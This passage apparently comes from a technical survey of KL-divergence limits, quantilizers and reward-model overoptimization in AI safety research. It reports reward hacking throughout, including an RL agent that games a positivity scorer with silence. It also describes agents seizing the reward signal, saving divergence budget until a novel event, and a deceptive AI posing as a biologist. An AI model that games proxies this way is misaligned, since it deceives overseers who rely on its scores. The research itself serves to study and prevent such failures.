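The KL divergence of π from π0 is therefore at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, over the rest of the agent's life. The agent can switch to maximizing and continue indefinitely without exceeding this total. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the total would be 693 nats, which is less than 0.001 nats per action over a million actions. The inequality also limits every ratio to 2^Δ, so replacing the KL limit with a quantilizer's cap would prevent the switch only if the cap were below 2^Δ.

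More demonstrations help little. They can make Δ larger only by including simple events that had not happened before, and there is always another simple event still to come. For example, "the clock has reached step one billion" is easy to describe and has never happened before that step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent that does not need to act soon can copy the imitator until such an event and save its KL allowance for afterwards.

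Cohen and colleagues take the claim that maximizing reward is harmful from other work, and their theorem doesn't prove it. They consider settings where near-optimal reward requires something unacceptable, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and they assume an agent clever enough to find such a strategy. One part of Δ is hard to interpret because it depends on the imitator's probability for the whole history so far. Choosing the target reward carefully can make that part smaller.

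No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and a real network might rule out the switch without evidence against it. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry people as learning systems become more careful. That seems a reasonable warning, but it doesn't give the size of Δ for any actual model.

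### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student, and a separate program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded. The reference distribution was Mixtral's predictions for the teacher. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, so shorter exchanges left room for more scored replies.

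The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning anything. They then built a policy whose total KL divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also sent empty replies, which the scoring program rated as neutral, worth 0.5 each. The first few empty messages used much of the agent's allowance. After that, the model assigned high probability to more empty messages, so each one used little of what remained. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it moved toward the same pattern but couldn't sustain it reliably.

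As the judge, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than that of the agent allowed 10 nats of total divergence 85% of the time, and better than that of the agent allowed 20 nats 89% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same total allowance halved the permitted divergence per token, but empty messages did not become less common at 10 nats and became more common at 20.

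Under a limit of 10 nats, an agent can usually behave in a way that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like the student's with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the training data than from the model of them, but they didn't measure this. The experiment also covers only one model and one reward, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because that agent had learned too little. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that maximizing policies are simple. It does provide good evidence that an optimizer can push a predictive model into a simple, unusual pattern with only a small, one-time divergence from it.

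### Asking for help instead of guessing

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, a *pessimistic* imitator. It considers all the predictors that remain plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

In the running example, suppose two predictors are equally plausible:

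| | A | B | C | D | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | – |
| Predictor 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.02 | – |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.02 |

The reference used so far is the average, which gives D a probability of 1%. At β = 2, the tilted policy raises this to 50%. The pessimistic imitator gives D a probability of zero, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from it can take D.

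If the true description of the person's behaviour is among the plausible predictors, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Using the imitator's probability instead of the person's as the denominator in log(π/π0) therefore can't reduce the divergence, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. If the true description was on the original list, designers can keep it among the plausible predictors with any chosen probability below one by retaining enough of them.

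Keeping more predictors means asking for help more often, and in an unfamiliar situation the predictors might disagree so much that the agent can do almost nothing but ask. An earlier theorem limits this over time. It shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so the probability of asking can be 10% or more only a finite number of times.

Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because the exact calculation is intractable. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and comparing their predictions might help, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might make the same mistake. Pessimism also does not protect against anything the trusted people sometimes do themselves.

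### Later replies

In a LessWrong discussion of the work by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another doubted that imitation is more limited than reward, since anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behaviour to it as well. A third replied that rewards often extend further, because people can recognize a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if it took steps that no person would have thought of. This seems right, and it means that a reference distribution based on human actions can exclude good strategies as well as bad ones. Cohen and colleagues promise only "decently-superhuman performance".

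The discussion also compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a classifier gets them badly wrong. One suggestion was to apply the KL penalty to summaries of a text as well as to its tokens, because a conversation made of silence would look strange in summary. A limit on summaries would add something only if it were tighter or used a better model of normal summaries, because summarizing can't increase a KL divergence. If the distribution of conversations is within 10 nats of the model's, the distribution of their summaries is too.

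A reply in another forum discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suggests that the penalty mostly works sentence by sentence. It keeps a model from writing gibberish but does little to restrain its plans, so the model can produce elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking. This is an intuition, not a measurement, but it fits the one-time penalty in the theorem, because once a text has begun to argue for an exploit, a predictive model will assign a high probability to the argument continuing.

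The choice of starting model still matters without the penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) finds that when a model learns from its own outputs, reinforcement learning tends toward the solutions, among the many that solve the new task, with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The starting model then acts as a reference, though nobody chose it for that purpose. This tendency favours fooling a checker if that takes a smaller change than doing the work.

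## How tight should the limit be, and how much usefulness is left?

Even with a good reference distribution, designers must decide how far the agent may depart from it. A tight limit keeps the agent close to what people already do, and loosening it gives the agent access to both better actions and worse exploits.

### Varying q in the running example

The table shows what the quantilizer does in the running example as q falls.

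| q | Probability of D | Proxy reward | Hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.56 | 0.4 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 2.40 | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.80 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 3.60 | 4.0 | −0.40 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The best setting is q = 0.2. At that point the quantilizer has dropped A and B, and tightening the selection further only replaces C with D. The proxy reward keeps rising, so it doesn't show that the best setting has been passed.

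To find the best q, designers need to know k, the average hidden cost under the reference. For q between 0.01 and 0.2, the expected proxy reward is 2 + 0.08/q and the limit on hidden cost is k/q, so the guaranteed value is

2 + (0.08 − k)/q.

If k is below 0.08, this rises as q falls, so the best choice is q = 0.01, at which the agent always takes D. The same calculation gives a best q of 0.2 for k between 0.08 and 0.28, and 0.5 for k between 0.28 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the agent should copy the reference.

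Underestimating k does much more harm than overestimating it. The true k is 0.2. Designers who think it is 0.5 choose q = 0.5 and lose 0.24 compared with the best setting, while those who think it is 0.05 choose q = 0.01 and lose 11.4. Because the guaranteed value is linear in k, designers with several estimates should use the average, weighted by probability, and one high estimate can dominate it. If they are 90% sure that k is 0.05 but allow a 10% chance that it is 1, the average is 0.145 and they should choose q = 0.2.

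### The rise and fall of true reward

Designers who can measure the true objective can look for the best limit by experiment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made such experiments affordable by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or PPO.

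The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted two simple curves:

- for best-of-n, d·(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues proposed the first curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

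The curves imply that best-of-n over-optimizes gradually. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at a thousand samples, the score would return to its starting level at about 50 billion. Nothing comparable slows reinforcement learning, because each training step starts from the policy the last one produced. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

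Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimization. The size of the language model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar result, so a limit that suits one method can be wrong for the other. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It acted like stopping early, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

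These experiments used models that are now several generations old, though the general shape of the curves has held up better than any particular number. The gold model also has none of a real judge's blind spots, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

### How much optimization can the data support?

More comparisons improved the gold score, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model.

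Suppose each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. People have compared M pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the prompt or the rewards. The reference picks a relevant response without regard to its reward, so it earns μ on average. A policy that has seen the comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K then gains at most

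σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain twice. The first bound comes from the inequality behind the robust set of an entropy bonus, with the excess reward R − μ in place of the error. For any s > 0,

gain ≤ s·K + s·log E[exp((R − μ)/s)] = s·K + σ²/(2s),

where the average is under the reference. The best choice is s = σ/√(2K), which gives σ·√(2K).

The second bound depends on the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the largest excess reward among the relevant responses that people compared, or zero if none is positive. For any t > 0, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over those responses. Its average is therefore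 at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). Since exp(t·E[Z]) can't exceed the average of exp(tZ), taking logarithms gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t gives σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy whose gain, for large K and M, is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to learn the full ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant ones and takes the best, which is best-of-n sampling. Noisy comparisons give the same result in the limit, because each response's share of wins still reveals the ranking.

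The allowed gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2σ, and 3 million raise that limit to 4.7σ.

#### What this implies for K

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimization. With ten times as many comparisons, K should rise by only 2.3 nats. The number of samples in best-of-n, and 1/q for a quantilizer, should grow in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

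The theorem supports the first half of that advice better than the second. In the construction, the proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons, so the expected proxy gain always equals the expected true gain. Optimizing past log(pM) then does no harm, though it brings no further gain. But the proxy in the running example gives D a high score that no comparison supports, and real reward models can make the same kind of mistake. So log(pM) estimates where the gains stop, and harm could begin earlier. The model also assumes normally distributed rewards, which excludes heavy-tailed errors. Nobody knows p, and changing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the recommended K by 4.6 nats.

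#### The experiment

The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama family, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset and had a fixed language model write 600 responses to each. They paired off the responses and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. They then found the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling with each proxy reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

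For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Results were similar for the larger proxies, at 97% to 99%, and with exponential tilting in place of best-of-N. Adding noise that flipped about a third of the labels lowered the fit to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

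This is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in log M explained 99.0% in the first case and fit slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M is nearly linear in log M over this range, where it only rises from 2.5 to 3.6. For the larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fit better by a statistically significant margin. The fits are to the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the rule for K. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, so some of the benefit could come from the variety of prompts. They tilted a fixed pool of responses instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with human judges to future work.

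### When the mistake is a catastrophe

In the experiments above, exceeding the best limit lowers quality somewhat. Marklund and colleagues consider much worse mistakes in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the source of the power-grid example. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best average value that a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or the true objective. A robot controlled by a randomly initialized neural network would probably fall over, which is useless but does little harm. The second is the value of maximizing an objective unrelated to the true one, with full knowledge of the environment. A superintelligent robot that did this might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.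 They assume that the second baseline is far worse than the first, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

#### The information in a safe objective

They then ask how many bits of information about the true objective a proxy must contain for a fully informed maximizer to stay above the threshold. Let V be the threshold and let v be the value of maximizing an unrelated objective, plus half a standard deviation. Let α be the highest probability, for any one outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Their first theorem gives

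bits ≥ (1/α)·[V·log₂(V/v) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))].

The expression in brackets is a KL divergence between two biased coins.

A simplified version shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. The outcomes are divided at random into L groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, but the designers don't know which, so the outcome the proxy scores highest in each group must usually be safe. Raising the chance that this outcome is safe from 0.1% to 90% takes at least 8.5 bits of information about the group. Information about one group doesn't help with any other, so the total is at least 8.5·L bits. That is about a megabyte if L is a million and about a terabyte if L is a trillion.

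Marklund and colleagues suggest that for the coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations. The terabyte figure is the length of a description of one outcome, whereas the factor in brackets depends on how rare safe outcomes are. That factor reaches terabytes only if fewer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion outcomes are safe.

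The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of another. People generalize much better than that, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. An extended version lets similar outcomes share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes are about equally easy to reach. Their calculation assumes the extreme case, where the agent can reach either every outcome in a group of similar ones or none. If each outcome instead had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being within reach, a group of ten million would almost always contain one the agent could reach, and the factor 1/α would drop to about 1. The result is therefore most worrying for objectives whose exceptions follow no pattern that designers could teach.

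The designers must also set the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues see continual feedback as a promising way to avoid this problem, because designers could correct the objective as they watch the agent work.

#### A limit that is just right

For designers who can't supply that much information, the paper gives a result called Goldilocks' Law. The agent maximizes the proxy with the usual KL penalty, measured from a reference policy that picks at random among the best uninformed policies. However few bits the designers can convey, some proxy that can be specified in that many bits, combined with some β, gives a higher true value than the uninformed baseline. With that proxy and β, the agent also avoids catastrophe on average, because the catastrophe threshold is no higher than the baseline.

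The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent noise. As in fine-tuning, the first small step away from the reference changes the true value in proportion to the covariance between the true value and the proxy. Because the noise is independent, this covariance is η times the variance of the true value. That variance is positive if some of the uninformed policies are better than others, in which case a small enough step increases the true value.

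In the running example, by contrast, the covariance is negative and no finite β helps. The theorem guarantees only that some proxy works, which may not be the designers' own. It doesn't show how to find β or how large the improvement is, and the improvement could be tiny, especially when η is small. The paper's claim that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes" is therefore stronger than what it proves.

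This protection also depends on the assumption that uninformed behaviour is harmless. That is reasonable for the power grid, because random edits would rarely pass review. But in the running example, choosing uniformly among the four actions is worth −1.75, because one of them is an easily reached exploit. Driving a car at random would also be dangerous. Designers can make the assumption more realistic by keeping dangerous controls out of reach until the agent has shown some competence.

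In fine-tuning, the reference is a pretrained language model, which encodes a lot of information about software, people and institutions and can write code that passes review. An agent can stay close to this reference and still be competent. The argument that ignorance prevents disaster therefore doesn't apply to language models, and their safety has to come from how they normally behave.

Lastly, the definition of safety is based on average value. Rewards in the paper lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the uninformed baseline is 0.5, and an agent earns 0.9 with 90% probability and −1 otherwise. Its average is 0.71, which is above the baseline, so the agent counts as safe despite a 10% chance of the worst possible outcome.

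### Can a limited optimizer do what people cannot?

Sceptics argue that the limit that keeps an agent safe also keeps it from being useful. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of sampling from a model of what good people do. A random good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Drawing more samples and keeping the best makes both more likely. The extra samples might include a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life, but they might also include a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Marklund and colleagues likewise think the promise of superintelligence lies in doing things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and that this requires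 rewarding outcomes.

A quantilizer can still be useful when successes are rare, if exploits are much rarer. Suppose the top-scoring plans under the reference consist of real successes, with total probability s, and exploits, with total probability h. A quantilizer with q = s + h chooses an exploit with probability h/(s + h). If successes are one in a million and exploits one in a billion, that probability is about 0.1%. The designers would have no useful guarantee, because the limit on hidden cost is about a million times the reference's average, but the agent would very probably succeed at something people almost never manage.

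The dispute over limited optimization depends largely on whether exploits are rarer than successes. Google DeepMind's intuition that hacking a reward takes more optimization than doing the task favours its defenders. That intuition seems right for many everyday tasks, but less likely to hold for very hard ones. Faking the results of a drug trial is probably easier than curing the disease, and if the proxy gives both the same score, no choice of q will help.

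Someone replying to the post argues that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems trained to maximize a reward, so the sceptic is wrong to compare them with the model they draw from. The reply adds that quantilizers suit tasks that need only a little filtering. This is a good defence of using quantilizers to improve on ordinary work, but anyone who makes it concedes most of the sceptic's point about extraordinary work.

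#### Loosening the limit in stages

The defenders' better answer is to raise the reference gradually. Another commenter proposes training a model on its own outputs, so that its baseline for pretty good biology research improves over time and each round needs only a small step.

By itself, this doesn't get around the limit. In the running example, one round at q = 0.1 raises the probability of D to 10%. A second round that uses the result as its reference selects D every time, as a single round at q = 0.01 would. But the first round makes the exploit easier to find. Fifty draws from the original reference have about a 40% chance of including D, compared with 99.5% for fifty draws from the new one. If people review those draws before anyone acts on them, and remove D, the second round always selects C and is worth 2.

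Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model partway through. Splitting a distance d into k equal parts, with fresh comparisons for each, would add b·d·log k to the gold score. At the original peak the score is b·d, so by this formula one extra reward model (k = 2) would raise it by 69%. They assumed that the curve's coefficients a and b stay the same in each round and that the distances add up, and they did not test the prediction.

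The other result is that resetting the reference to the latest model after each round of training worked better than theory predicts. In theory, i rounds of tilting at strength β give the same policy as one round at β/i, so resetting should be no better than loosening the penalty on a schedule. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* found that the schedule clearly beat a fixed β, but resetting did better still. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the model near a region where the reward model has proved accurate.

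A sceptic would reply that a path of small steps could still lead from an average person to a very dangerous system. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the staged approach offers little reassurance but is better than asking directly for a superhuman model, which seems fair. The staged approach can reach work that people could not do at the start, but its safety depends on reviewers recognizing exploits at each stage, which gets harder as the work moves further beyond what they could do themselves.

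A limit also doesn't correct the error in the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because the agent still optimizes the same faulty proxy, only over a smaller set of policies. The paper favors correcting the reward first. In the running example, the best quantilizer is worth 1.4, while an agent whose proxy included the hidden cost of D would need no limit and be worth 2.
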